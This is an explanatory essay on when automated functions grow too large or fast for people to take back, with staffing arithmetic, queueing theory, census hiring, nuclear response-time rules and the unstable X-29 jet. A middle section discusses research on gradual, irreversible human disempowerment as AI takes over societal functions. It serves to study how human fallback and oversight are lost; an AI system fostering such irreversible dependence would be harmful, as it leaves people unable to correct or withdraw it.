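# When an automated function grows too large or too fast for people to take back

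## Lost skill and outgrown capacity are different obstacles

*Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes automation as "the independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a person used to do the work. A function here means a continuing job that an organisation or a society needs done, such as screening posts on a social network or keeping an electricity grid in balance.

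Organisations that automate a function tend to assume that people could take it back if the machine failed or the public changed its mind. That assumption can be false for two different reasons. People may have forgotten how to do the work, or may never have learned. Or the work may have grown so large or so fast that no staff anyone could realistically assemble would keep up, however skilled they were. Psychologists and engineers have written about lost skill for more than forty years. They have written much less about outgrown capacity, and the usual remedies for lost skill do not help with it.

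### Stopping the machine and resuming the work

Resuming a function after stopping the automated system means having people do the work well enough to serve its purpose for as long as the system stays off. The arrangement for people to take over is called the manual fallback.

Law on AI deals mostly with stopping systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people in charge can override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, or interrupt it with a "stop" button that brings it to a safe halt. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for one class of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for another, according to the AI Act Documents site's *Article 14* page. The article doesn't require an organisation to keep staff who could do the work while the system is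 off, so an agency could comply in full and still be unable to stop the system without leaving essential work undone.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of how AI might contribute to catastrophe, argues that an organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. For Sienicki and Sienicki, what matters is whether delegation can be reversed in practice, and a nominal right to withdraw it is little evidence that it can be. They therefore list independent fallback capacity separately from the ability to interrupt a component, but offer no scale for measuring either.

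People can sometimes take back only part of an automated function's work. When Britain's automatic flight-plan processing failed in August 2023, staff processed plans by hand, but much too slowly for a normal day's traffic.

### The restored-skill test

One way to tell lost skill from outgrown capacity is to ask whether the function could run at today's volume and speed if everyone who did the job before automation came back tomorrow, at full skill and with working tools. If it could, the obstacle is lost skill, which training can in principle supply. If it could not, capacity is an obstacle, and making those same people better at the job will not help.

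Suppose six technicians in a hospital laboratory used to examine 120 blood samples a day under the microscope, and a machine has done this for the past fifteen years. The hospital still sends 120 samples a day, but nobody left in the laboratory can reliably tell a cancerous cell from a harmless one. The laboratory has lost only skill, since the original six technicians could still get the results out by evening if they came back.

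Suppose a customs office once had forty clerks who checked 4,000 parcel declarations a day. Software took over, clearance became quick and almost free, and sellers who used to ship in bulk began posting goods one at a time. The office now receives 400,000 declarations a day. The clerks still check a sample by hand every week and are as skilled as ever, but if the software stopped, they could clear only one parcel in a hundred.

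A bank can face both obstacles at once. Its thirty fraud analysts used to review the previous day's suspicious card payments and telephone the customers. Software now accepts or refuses two million payments a day, each in under a second, while the shopper waits at the till. The analysts have retired, and their successors have only ever adjusted the software. Retraining would restore the lost skill, but thirty people still could not check two million payments a day, and each person would still need a few minutes to look into an account.

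The customs office has a volume gap, a shortfall that more people could close in principle. Forty clerks cannot do the work, but four thousand could by dividing it among themselves. The bank has both a volume gap and a speed gap, a shortfall that more people cannot close because each response is due sooner than any person can give it.

How much a volume gap matters depends on the feasible workforce, meaning the largest trained and equipped staff that an organisation could assemble for the function within a stated time and budget. This can include new recruits as well as former staff. The gap is an expensive inconvenience if the customs service could recruit and train 4,000 clerks in a year at a price the treasury would pay, but a real barrier if it could find only 400. Simple arithmetic gives the number of people a given volume requires, but finding the pace beyond which extra people stop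 helping takes evidence about human response times. Some of today's volume may also be dispensable. The customs service might decide to let most small parcels through without inspection, so failing the test at present volume does not prove that people could no longer serve the function's purpose.

The FAA's rules contain an undeveloped version of the same distinction. Designers must not make systems "so reliant on automation or on human skills degraded by automation use" that people can no longer recover from an emergency or run the system by hand. This wording treats reliance and degraded skill as separate ways of losing the manual option. Another rule requires designers to let users override the automation, except when there is too little time for a person to decide. That exception describes a speed gap without using the term. But the FAA asks only for "a balance" between efficiency and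 the ability to operate manually, and gives no method for finding out which of the two obstacles a particular system faces.

### The classic account of lost skill

The best-known treatment of the skill problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Computers had taken over much of the routine control in these plants, while operators stayed on to watch the automatic system and step in when it failed. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement deprives operators of the practice they need to step in.

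An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may take over as a novice. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Many of the people watching automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a worry that the new systems relied on those old skills, which later generations of operators would not have.

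Watching an automated system is also hard. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, no person can check in real time that it is making them correctly.

Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter load than normal. They also need time to learn what the process is doing. In manually run plants, people might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to do this, but a sudden failure allows no such interval. Even perfect skill would not remove that delay, so speed is as much a problem as competence. Bainbridge's remedies are mostly forms of practice, such as a spell of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. This leads to the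 paper's "final irony" that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training people.

Bainbridge recognised that some failures happen too fast for anyone to handle. If a process can go wrong within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. If an emergency calls for more separate actions than the time allows, machines should take some of them and a highly practised operator the rest. The paper thus treats speed as a property of emergencies, but it does not cover growth. Bainbridge takes the size of the plant as given and asks whether the crew can still run it. The paper mentions a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the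 process to manual, whereas the clerks at the customs office could not work manually for even an hour.

Later work has largely confirmed the diagnosis and stayed within its scope. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review published three decades later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) gathers more recent measurements. After twelve weeks of working with AI assistance, nineteen experienced endoscopists found 21% fewer precancerous growths (in relative terms) when they worked without it. Students who had practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than a control group on unaided exams.

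The Effective Altruism Forum post *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* poses a practical question: could an institution run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week? The post distinguishes real fallback, which teams have drilled, from fake fallback, which exists only in slide decks. In an imagined exercise at a chemical plant, a junior operator realises that they have never run a distillation column without the AI optimiser except in training slides. Lost skill is the right worry there, because the size of the equipment limits the amount of work. A drill at the customs office would have to take place at full volume, because a drill on a quiet morning would show only that the clerks can still read a declaration, not that they can keep up with the workload.

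### Why it matters whether a handover can be reversed

Losing the manual option at a single plant is a safety problem. Some researchers think the same loss across a whole society would be worse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thought, without any sudden seizure of power. They argue that these systems serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, they suggest, is that the systems have never been able to run without people. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep them tolerably content, and even brutal regimes eventually collapse if they fail to support basic human needs. That protection weakens once machines can fill those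 roles.

Reversal matters so much to Kulveit and colleagues because a society that can take its functions back can correct a bad handover. They fear an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, and they warn in their conclusion of a position from which recovery is impossible. They attribute this danger to competition, which punishes any firm or state that keeps people in the loop, and to the tendency of losses in one system to spread to the others and disable the usual means of changing course.

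Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour in the economy to be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". This is the closest they come to saying that a function becomes irreversible once it outgrows the available workforce, but it is a claim about supervising the work, not doing it. They also suggest that financial markets might move too quickly for people to take part. They list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as a question for future research.

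Their argument depends on people no longer being needed, whereas the restored-skill test is about whether people could still handle the work if they regained the skill. People can be unneeded and still able to do the work, as at the hospital laboratory, where nobody needs the six technicians but they could return tomorrow. At the customs office, people could not take over again. This weakens the bargaining position of anyone who wants to return the function to people, because a threat to stop using the software would not be credible.

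Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance, political conflict and changes of mind, any of which could divert or reverse the process. This is a good objection where the will to reverse is concerned. It is strongest early on, when opposition could still keep a function from outgrowing its workforce. A movement that won late would have the will to reverse but would still face 400,000 declarations on its first morning.

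A system shows hysteresis when its present state depends on its history, so that removing the cause of a change does not undo the change. Park and colleagues built a mathematical model in which loss of skill alone produces hysteresis. People hand over more work as AI outperforms them, their skill decays in proportion to what they hand over, and they relearn at a rate that depends on the skill they still have. In simulations, average human skill stays above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 while AI capability is below 0.8 of expert level, but falls to about 0.16 when AI capability is at 0.9. Taking the AI away then helps very little, because too little skill remains to build on. The strength of this result depends on an assumed, very low rate of learning from scratch, and the researchers fitted the forgetting rate in each of their four example fields to a single observation. The model also has no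 variable for the amount of work, so a population that regains its skill has recovered by definition.

Growth in volume can make an automated function hard to hand back to people even if they have lost none of their skills. Switching off the customs software would not make sellers go back to shipping in bulk, at least not by the next day.

A point of no return is the stage after which no realistic effort would let people resume a function well enough to serve its purpose. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, proposes roughly this kind of threshold for governments. Once human expertise falls below a certain level, rebuilding it would compete for money with crisis response and better-performing AI systems, and institutions following their ordinary incentives would never fund it. Sahoo's simulations put the threshold 15 to 20 years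 away without countermeasures and 25 to 35 years away with them, but these figures come from a speculative model set around 2049 and are best read as an illustration. The economic reasoning is more useful because it identifies the barrier as what institutions would be willing to pay for, while leaving open whether they could still rebuild the expertise.

Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter standard of proof, under which a claim of irreversibility needs evidence of the mechanism that removes the realistic alternatives. A society's failure to recover by some date does not show that it cannot recover. By that standard, a workforce that is out of practice is weak evidence, since people can train. A required staff many times larger than the feasible workforce is much stronger evidence. A deadline too short for people to meet is stronger still, although whoever set it may be able to move it.

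## How many people a given volume would need

Handling time is the time one trained person takes to complete one item. Multiplying it, in hours, by the number of items that arrive per hour gives the load, which is the number of people who must be working at once to keep up. An organisation has to employ several times that many.

### From items to employees

A hypothetical company screens a million items a day, which arrive evenly over 24 hours and take a person 30 seconds each to handle. That is 41,667 items an hour, enough to keep 347 people busy at any given time, and 8,333 hours of work a day.

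Nobody works for 24 hours, or for every minute of a shift. If each person does six productive hours in an eight-hour shift and spends the rest on breaks, meetings and training, the company needs 8,333 ÷ 6, or about 1,389 people on duty each day. It also has to cover weekends, holidays and illness. If the work runs all year and each employee works 220 days, the company must employ 1,389 × 365 ÷ 220, or about 2,300 people. In general:

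staff employed = load × (24 ÷ productive hours per shift) × (365 ÷ days worked per year)

With these working hours, the payroll is 6.6 times the load. At a hundred times the volume, the same company would have 833,333 hours of work a day and need about 139,000 people on duty and 230,000 on the payroll.

Health planners use the same arithmetic. WHO's *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition*, describes a method that sets a standard time for each part of a health worker's job. Planners start with the time a worker has available in a year. *Workload Assessment of Technical Staff in a Clinical Laboratory in South India* subtracted 78 days of holidays and leave from 312 possible working days, which left 234 days, or 1,872 hours. Planners then divide the available time by the time per task to get one person's yearly output, which *Projected health workforce requirements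 and shortage for addressing the disease burden*, a modelling study of Africa, calls the standard workload. In the invented company, one person working 1,320 productive hours at 120 items an hour handles 158,400 items a year, so 365 million items would again require about 2,300 employees.

The result depends a good deal on local working conditions. The midwives in *Midwives workload in the context of free maternal healthcare*, a study from Kananga in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had a four-day week, or 208 working days a year. Holidays and annual leave reduced that to 168 days, before any sickness or training. If the invented company's staff worked 168 days a year, it would need about 3,000 people instead of 2,300.

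### Why the staff must exceed the load

The formula for load is a case of Little's law, a theorem about queues that the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. The average number of items in a system equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a maternity ward with five births a day and an average stay of 2.5 days, which will hold 12.5 mothers on average. If the system includes only the items that someone is working on, the average time spent there is the handling time and the average number of items is the load.

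The proof starts with the total time that all items spend in the system during a day. Dividing this total by the length of the day gives the average number of items present, and dividing it by the number of items gives the average time each one spent there. The average number present therefore equals the average time multiplied by the arrival rate. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, points out that this holds for any pattern of arrivals and any order of service.

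However, the law gives only an average. Little and Graves warn that the ward would need more than 13 beds, because some days are busier than others. An organisation whose work arrives unevenly has the same problem with staff, because people who are idle for a quiet quarter of an hour cannot save that time for a later rush.

The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how much spare staff a telephone exchange needs, and call centres still use the result, known as Erlang C. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in *Telephone Call Centers*, set out the formula. If R is the load and N the number of people answering, the chance that a caller has to wait is

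C = A ÷ (A + B)

where A = (R^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − R), and B is the sum of R^m ÷ m! for every whole number m from 0 to N − 1. The share of callers still waiting after a time T is C × e^(−(N − R) × T ÷ S), where S is the handling time.

Suppose a help line gets 60 calls an hour and each takes five minutes, so the calls take five hours of work per hour, a load of 5. With exactly five people, the queue would grow without limit. Six people could keep up, but callers would wait about three minutes on average. Eight people would answer about 86% of calls within 20 seconds, and only about 17% of callers would have to wait. Seven people would answer only 72% within 20 seconds, so a help line that promises to answer 80% of calls in that time needs eight.

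At ten times the load, keeping the same promise takes 57 people for a load of 50, and the margin falls from 60% to 14%. Independent callers rarely all ring at once, and the more of them there are, the more their ups and downs cancel out. One large pool also avoids having a clerk idle in one office while a queue builds up in another. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain that typical fluctuations grow only with the square root of the load, so a sensible staff is the load plus some multiple of its square root. If the multiple is one, the invented company needs 19 people on top of its load of 347, a margin of about 5%. At a hundred times the volume, the margin is about 0.5%.

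Real arrivals vary more than Erlang C assumes. The formula assumes that callers act independently, that they arrive at a steady average rate, and that none of them gives up. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examined calls to New York City's 311 information line on 96 weekdays in 2017 and found much larger swings than those assumptions would produce, especially at busy times of day. It proposes a staffing margin that grows with the load raised to a power between one half and one, and the New York data imply a power of about 0.6. With that power, a hundredfold increase in load cuts the percentage margin to about a sixth of what it was, compared with a tenth under the square-root rule.

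The margin also depends on how long the work can wait. A team answering e-mails can let them pile up in the afternoon and clear them in the evening, so it needs few more people than the average load requires. A team that must answer within seconds needs enough people for its busiest minutes. At very large volumes, though, nearly all of the required staff are needed for the load itself.

### Richardson's forecast factory

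In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson estimated how many people it would take to forecast the weather by solving equations for air pressure and wind across a grid covering the globe, a method not yet in use. He had worked through one example by hand while serving as an ambulance driver in France during the First World War. At the time, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living.

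*Richardson's Forecast-factory* (Lynch, 1993) retraces Richardson's estimate. Richardson supposed that, with practice, an average human computer might work ten times as fast as he had, so that 32 people could calculate three hours of weather for two columns of air in three hours. He counted 3,200 columns over the globe and left out 1,200 in the tropics, where the weather is often predictable anyway. He then multiplied 32 by the remaining 2,000 and got what he called "a staggering figure" of 64,000 people just to keep pace with the weather.

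Richardson's estimate of 64,000 people was too low. In his introduction to a 1965 reprint of Richardson's book, the mathematician Sydney Chapman pointed out that there should have been four times as many grid squares, which raised the staff to 256,000. Lynch thinks this figure is too high. The grid did have 12,800 squares, but each team of 32 handled two of them, so the globe needed 6,400 teams, or 204,800 people. Lynch suspects that Richardson was thinking of one hemisphere, which has 3,200 pairs of squares. Leaving out 1,200 tropical pairs gives 2,000 teams, or exactly 64,000 people.

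Even 204,800 people could calculate the weather only as fast as it happened. Lynch allowed for calculating five times faster, which raises the staff to just over a million. These figures count only the people working at any one moment, but the work would have to continue day and night. With the invented company's shifts and holidays, Lynch's million would become about 6.8 million employees.

The handling time is the weakest number in the estimate. Richardson wrote that the sample forecast had taken "the best part of six weeks". Lynch shows that the staffing figures imply about 960 hours of work, which would fit into six weeks only if Richardson had worked day and night, and suggests that the work was more likely spread over two years. The tenfold gain from practice was a guess. If practised computers had been only five times as fast as Richardson, every total would double. The totals could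 also be too high, because Richardson says in the original passage, reproduced on the website Zhurnaly, that the estimate makes no allowance for the speed people gain when they split a complicated job into simple parts and specialise.

Nobody built the factory. Meteorologists made the first computer forecasts in 1950 on ENIAC, an early electronic machine. Global numerical forecasting has never had a human workforce that could take it back.

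### Handling time and the easy items

The number of people needed is directly proportional to handling time, so the staffing estimate is only as accurate as the estimate of handling time. The table uses the invented company's working hours throughout.

| Items people see each day | Average handling time | Hours of work a day | People on duty each day | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 seconds | 2,778 | 463 | 768 |
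| 1,000,000 | 30 seconds | 8,333 | 1,389 | 2,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 minutes | 83,333 | 13,889 | 23,000 |
| 20,000 (hard items only) | 5 minutes | 1,667 | 278 | 461 |

The last row describes how many automated functions work in practice. Suppose 2% of the million items are hard and take five minutes each, while the rest take about 25 seconds, so the average is still 30 seconds. Software handles the easy items and passes the hard ones to people. The company then needs 461 employees for the hard items, a fifth of the staff it would need if people handled all the items.

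If the software stops, people have to look at every item to find out which ones are hard, and the company needs 2,300 people again. A manager who assumed the present staff of 461 could do the work manually would underestimate the number needed by a factor of five. Timing today's reviewers at five minutes an item and multiplying by a million items gives 23,000 people, which is ten times too many because those reviewers now see only the hardest cases.

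Gans and colleagues describe the same effect in call centres. They reported in 2003 that in many banks an automated telephone menu handled roughly 80% of customers' calls from start to finish. If that menu failed and customers kept ringing, five times as many calls would reach the staff, though most of the extra calls would be simple requests. Moving calls to a machine changes the number left for staff and their average handling time, so a planner has to estimate both again.

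A simple rule can do some of the sorting. During a failure, a customs office could keep part of the saving in staff time by inspecting only parcels above a certain declared value, but it would miss anything hidden in the others. So a staffing estimate should state which items people would see, how long each would take, and who or what would do the sorting.

### How large a workforce can be

The feasible workforce, meaning the staff an organisation could really assemble, is harder to estimate than the load. The coverage ratio is the feasible workforce divided by the staff the load requires. Both numbers must count the same thing, either people on the payroll or people on duty. If the ratio is below 1, people cannot carry the whole load. The customs office described earlier had forty clerks and needed 4,000, so its existing staff gave a ratio of 0.01. If it could find and train enough people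 to have 400 clerks in total, the ratio would rise to 0.1.

Labour supply sets the outer limit, since only some people are willing and able to do the job. Gans and colleagues report that recruitment and training take two or three months in call centres, sometimes much longer, and that in many centres more than half the staff leave each year. With half its staff leaving each year, a company with 230,000 employees would lose 115,000 a year, or about 9,600 a month. If it could not recruit and train that many, it would never reach 230,000.

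New staff need workstations and supervisors. With eight-hour shifts spread evenly over the day, the invented company would need about 460 workstations at the original volume and 46,000 at a hundred times that volume. At one supervisor for every fifteen employees, the larger staff would need about 15,000 supervisors, preferably people who already knew the work.

Pay may be the tightest limit. If each employee costs $40,000 a year and completes 158,400 items, labour costs about 25 cents an item. Gans and colleagues report that staff account for 60% to 70% of operating costs in call centres. At that share, the full cost would be closer to 40 cents an item. This figure hardly falls as volume grows, so if an item is worth less than that to the organisation, a human workforce would need a subsidy at any volume.

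National censuses show how fast a very large workforce can grow when the job is simple and the date is known years ahead. For the 2020 US count, the Census Bureau planned to hire between 320,000 and 500,000 people to visit households that had not replied. It raised wages in 73% of counties to attract them, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Hiring for the visits began on 14 July 2020, and GAO reported that the bureau had hired 309,391 people by 18 August.

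In mid-August 2020, the US Census Bureau had about 220,000 trained census takers and needed more than 300,000 by the end of the month, according to PBS's *Watchdog says the U.S. census lacks door knockers needed for 2020 count*. More than a third of those hired were not turning up for training or for their assignments. According to US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, the workforce for the door-to-door visits peaked at 288,000, about half the number the Census Bureau had expected to hire.

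Hiring quickly also lowered the quality of the workforce. Government Executive's *Census Hired Hundreds of Thousands to Conduct Its 2020 Count* (2022) reported an inspector general's finding that the bureau had not properly vetted many recruits, and that people with criminal records had dealt directly with the public. GAO found that some census takers had worked without passing the required training assessment. A headcount that August would therefore have overstated the feasible workforce, which includes only people fit to do the job.

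The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year. The Census Bureau hired 711,362 people for the 2010 census, according to International Business Times' *Census Bureau Hiring Lags Previous Years, Threatening Count*, though fewer than that were at work on any one day.

India is now preparing a much larger count. IANS's *Gujarat* (2026) reported on 4 December that more than 150,000 enumerators and supervisors in that state alone are due to take a three-day course between 21 December 2026 and 10 January 2027. The organisers first trained more than 2,400 trainers for Gujarat and two neighbouring territories, about one for every sixty people on the Gujarat courses. A trainer can repeat a three-day course several times in those three weeks, but could not finish even one course if the job took three months to learn.

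At 100 million items a day, the invented company would need 230,000 employees. The US census had a peak workforce of 288,000, which would give a coverage ratio of 1.25. But the census needed those people for one summer, after about two years of preparation, and most of them took only a short course. The company would need its staff permanently, and probably at short notice. At a billion items a day, it would need 2.3 million employees, and a workforce the size of the census's would give a ratio of about 0.13. Gans and colleagues quote an estimate that all call centres in the United States together had 1.55 million agents in 1999.

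## Response times that extra staff cannot shorten

If the bank with two million card payments a day hired an analyst for every payment, each shopper would still wait several minutes at the till. Calculating how much work staff can finish in a day doesn't show how soon they can finish any one item.

### The parts of a response

A person responding to an event has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act. These steps mostly happen in order. For example, an operator can't know which valve to close before working out which pipe is leaking. After acting, people often have to wait for the effect, as when a pump takes time to fill a tank however quickly someone presses the switch.

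The fastest human responses involve almost no understanding or deciding. Someone waiting for a light to come on takes roughly 0.2 to 0.25 seconds to press a single button. Choosing among several buttons takes longer, and a driver surprised by an obstacle typically needs more than a second to start braking. The control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) estimates that people making continuous corrections, such as when balancing a broomstick on the palm, can keep up with movements of about two cycles a second.

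Decisions in a control room take far longer, and operators spend much of that time working out what is happening. This is why the operators Bainbridge described came in before their shifts began. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, staff took more than two hours to realise that a relief valve had stuck open, and a supervisor arriving for the next shift finally acted on it. Extra people can help with a diagnosis by seeing something the others have missed, but they cannot divide the work of understanding the problem among themselves.

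### Dividing one response among a team

People can share some parts of a response. A team that has to close twenty valves around a plant can send a person to each, though only after someone has worked out that the valves need closing. For a team of n people,

time needed = S + D ÷ n + C

where S is the time for the steps that must happen in order, D is the time one person would take over the steps that a team can divide, and C is the time the team spends on coordination.

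Suppose a response includes 20 seconds that cannot be divided among staff and 100 seconds of work that can. Ignoring time spent on coordination, one person takes 120 seconds, ten people take 30 and a hundred take 21, so the last ninety people save only nine seconds. A team of any size needs at least 20 seconds.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967. Under Amdahl's law, a program that spends a sixth of its running time on steps that must happen in order can run at most six times faster, however many processors share the rest. The team in the example has the same limit, since 20 seconds is a sixth of 120.

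Coordination can make a large team slower than a small one. Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, argued in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. Experienced staff have to stop to teach the newcomers, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Even brief coordination matters when time is short. The last column of the table assumes that briefing each extra person takes half a second.

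| People | Time without coordination | Time with half a second per extra person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 34.5 seconds |
| 14 | 27.1 seconds | 33.6 seconds |
| 100 | 21 seconds | 70.5 seconds |

At that price fourteen is the best size for the team, and a hundred people take twice as long as fourteen.

The time margin is the time available for a response minus the time people need to give it. If the deadline is 40 seconds, one person misses it by 80 seconds, but ten people meet it even after the briefing, so the function is only short of staff. If the deadline is 15 seconds, no team can meet it, because the sequential work alone takes 20 seconds. The function then has a speed gap, which exists only when even the best-sized team would be late. One person's lateness is not enough to prove a speed gap. Training and clearer alarms can shorten the sequential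 work, but only down to the time a practised person needs to see, think and move.

### Time margins in nuclear plants

For decades, nuclear engineers have compared the time available with the time people need, to decide which safety systems an operator may start by hand. According to *Item B-17* in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of safety issues, the search for a time criterion goes back to 1978, when plants relied on operators to act during certain disturbances. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) then set minimum times that designers had to allow before counting on an operator to act. If an action did not meet the criteria, designers had to provide automatic protection or redesign the system. The current version, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers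 how plants should validate and track these times.

NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) details how to compare the time available for a manual action with the time required. It was written for staff who review plants' plans to rely on manual work after a fire, such as opening a valve with a handwheel. The time available runs from the first cue to the moment when harm would occur if nobody acted. Engineers calculate it from how the fire would spread and how the reactor's heat and cooling would change. The time required covers diagnosis and implementation, and implementation includes fetching tools, walking to the right place, doing the job and checking that it has worked.

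A plant estimates the time required by walking through the task and talking to operators, then checks the estimate with a timed demonstration. The plant should choose the crew at random, without favouring those who trained most recently. The crew has to find the right procedure, collect tools from where they normally hang and put on breathing apparatus if a real fire would require it. Succeeding once in three attempts shows that an action is feasible, but it counts as reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions. The plant therefore needs spare time for locked doors, stiff handwheels, noise and other trouble that a drill cannot fully reproduce.

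The NRC does not require a fixed margin. In 2004 it consulted a panel of experts, whose answers suggested that the time available should be twice the time measured in a demonstration, so an action that takes 12 minutes in a drill would need 24. The commission later abandoned the regulation it had been drafting and kept the factor of two only as an illustration. A plant whose margin is too small may replace an over-cautious calculation with a more realistic one, or use several people instead of one to shorten the part of the work that can be divided. If neither is enough, it needs another form of protection, such as fire barriers and automatic sprinklers.

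Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that safety systems should start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, and that designers should not normally count on operators during that time. Suppose a crew would be ready to act 12 minutes after an alarm, the action takes ten minutes, and the safety system must be running by minute 45. Because the period is fixed, ONR's method counts the action from minute 30, so it ends at minute 40, five minutes before the deadline. If the system had to be running by minute 35, the plan would fail under ONR's method, even though the crew could probably finish by minute 22.

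ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes does not come from an analysis of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people make the most mistakes just after a fault begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet know what is happening. International guidance gives the same figure as an example for control rooms, and 60 minutes for work elsewhere on the site. ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks, such as when a crane driver already at the controls only has to stop the crane when an alarm sounds. The 30-minute rule therefore reflects the response time regulators are prepared to rely on, which is much longer than the shortest time in which people can act.

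Risk analysts replace this pass-or-fail comparison with a probability. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives a formula for the chance that a crew does not respond in time:

P = 1 − Φ(ln(T ÷ M) ÷ σ)

T is the time crews have to work out what to do, after subtracting the time the manual work takes. M is the median time they need to work it out, σ measures how much crews differ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. Suppose M is five minutes and σ is 0.5. If T is also five minutes, half of crews will be late. If T is ten minutes, the typical crew has five minutes to spare, but about 8% of crews will still be late. If T is fifteen minutes, 1.4% will be.

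Regulators also consider these response times when a nuclear plant wants to replace automatic actions with manual ones. The change can trigger a human-factors review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if it alters timing or workload and could affect safety.

### An aircraft that no pilot could steady

Some functions have never had a manual version. The X-29 was an American experimental jet with forward-swept wings, and the two that were built flew 422 research missions between 1984 and 1992, according to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021). A conventional aircraft is stable, so if a gust lifts its nose, the airflow tends to push it down again. This stability usually depends on a tail that presses downwards, which adds drag. The X-29's designers gave up stability to avoid that drag, so any small movement of the nose would keep growing until something corrected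 it.

Bosworth and Cox (1989) report in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft* that a disturbance to the aircraft's motion doubled in about 0.15 seconds in the worst conditions. It would grow to two and a half times its original size in the 0.2 seconds that the simplest human reaction takes, and a hundredfold within a second. The flight computers issued up to 40 commands a second, so a disturbance could grow by only about 12% between corrections.

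Pilots can fly an unstable aircraft by hand if it diverges slowly enough, as the Wright brothers did. In the foreword to Johnsen's *Sweeping Forward* (2013), the test pilot Rogers Smith writes that the X-29 was much more unstable in pitch than the Wright Flyer, and recalls letters from technical experts warning NASA not to fly it.

Stein compares flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a stick one foot long, and explains the difficulty with a theorem by the engineer Hendrik Bode. A controller that suppresses some disturbances must amplify others, and it amplifies them more if the machine diverges quickly compared with the controller's own speed. In the simplest version, the smallest possible amplification is

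e^(π × p ÷ Ω)

where p is the rate at which disturbances grow and Ω is the highest frequency at which the controller still works accurately. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, modelled the X-29 again and found that p reached about 5 per second. Stein puts Ω at 10 to 15 radians per second for a person and 40 for the aircraft's control system. A pilot would therefore amplify some disturbances at least three to five times, and the control system about one and a half times. Grauer disputes Stein's reasons for the figure of 40 but confirms the general argument. A second pilot would change neither p nor Ω.

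Stein concedes that a pilot might manage without automatic help for a very short time, but NASA says that no pilot could fly the aircraft without a computer. NASA historian Christian Gelzer told CNN that engineers reckoned the aircraft would have broken up before the pilot could eject if all three flight computers had failed together.

The X-29's fallback was therefore another machine, an analog backup for each of its three digital computers. Grauer describes the backup as using a simpler method, with the aircraft's pitch rate as its only feedback. The aircraft would fail the restored-skill test even though its pilots were fully trained and in constant practice. The newer X-59, which NASA designed to make a quieter sonic boom, is also unstable in pitch and needs a flight control system to stay steady.

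### What people can do when the margin is negative

The X-29's pilots still decided where it went. When they moved the stick to command a manoeuvre, the computers moved the control surfaces to carry it out and keep the aircraft steady. Engineers on the ground decided in advance, over weeks and months, how the computers would respond, and the computers applied those decisions forty times a second. At first the engineers limited how sharply the aircraft could pitch, because they were unsure of their mathematical models and wanted the controls to be able to stop any motion they started. Pilots found the aircraft sluggish. Once flight tests had confirmed the models, Bosworth and Cox improved its handling by adjusting four numbers, which set how strongly the system reacted to three measurements and to the pilot's stick.

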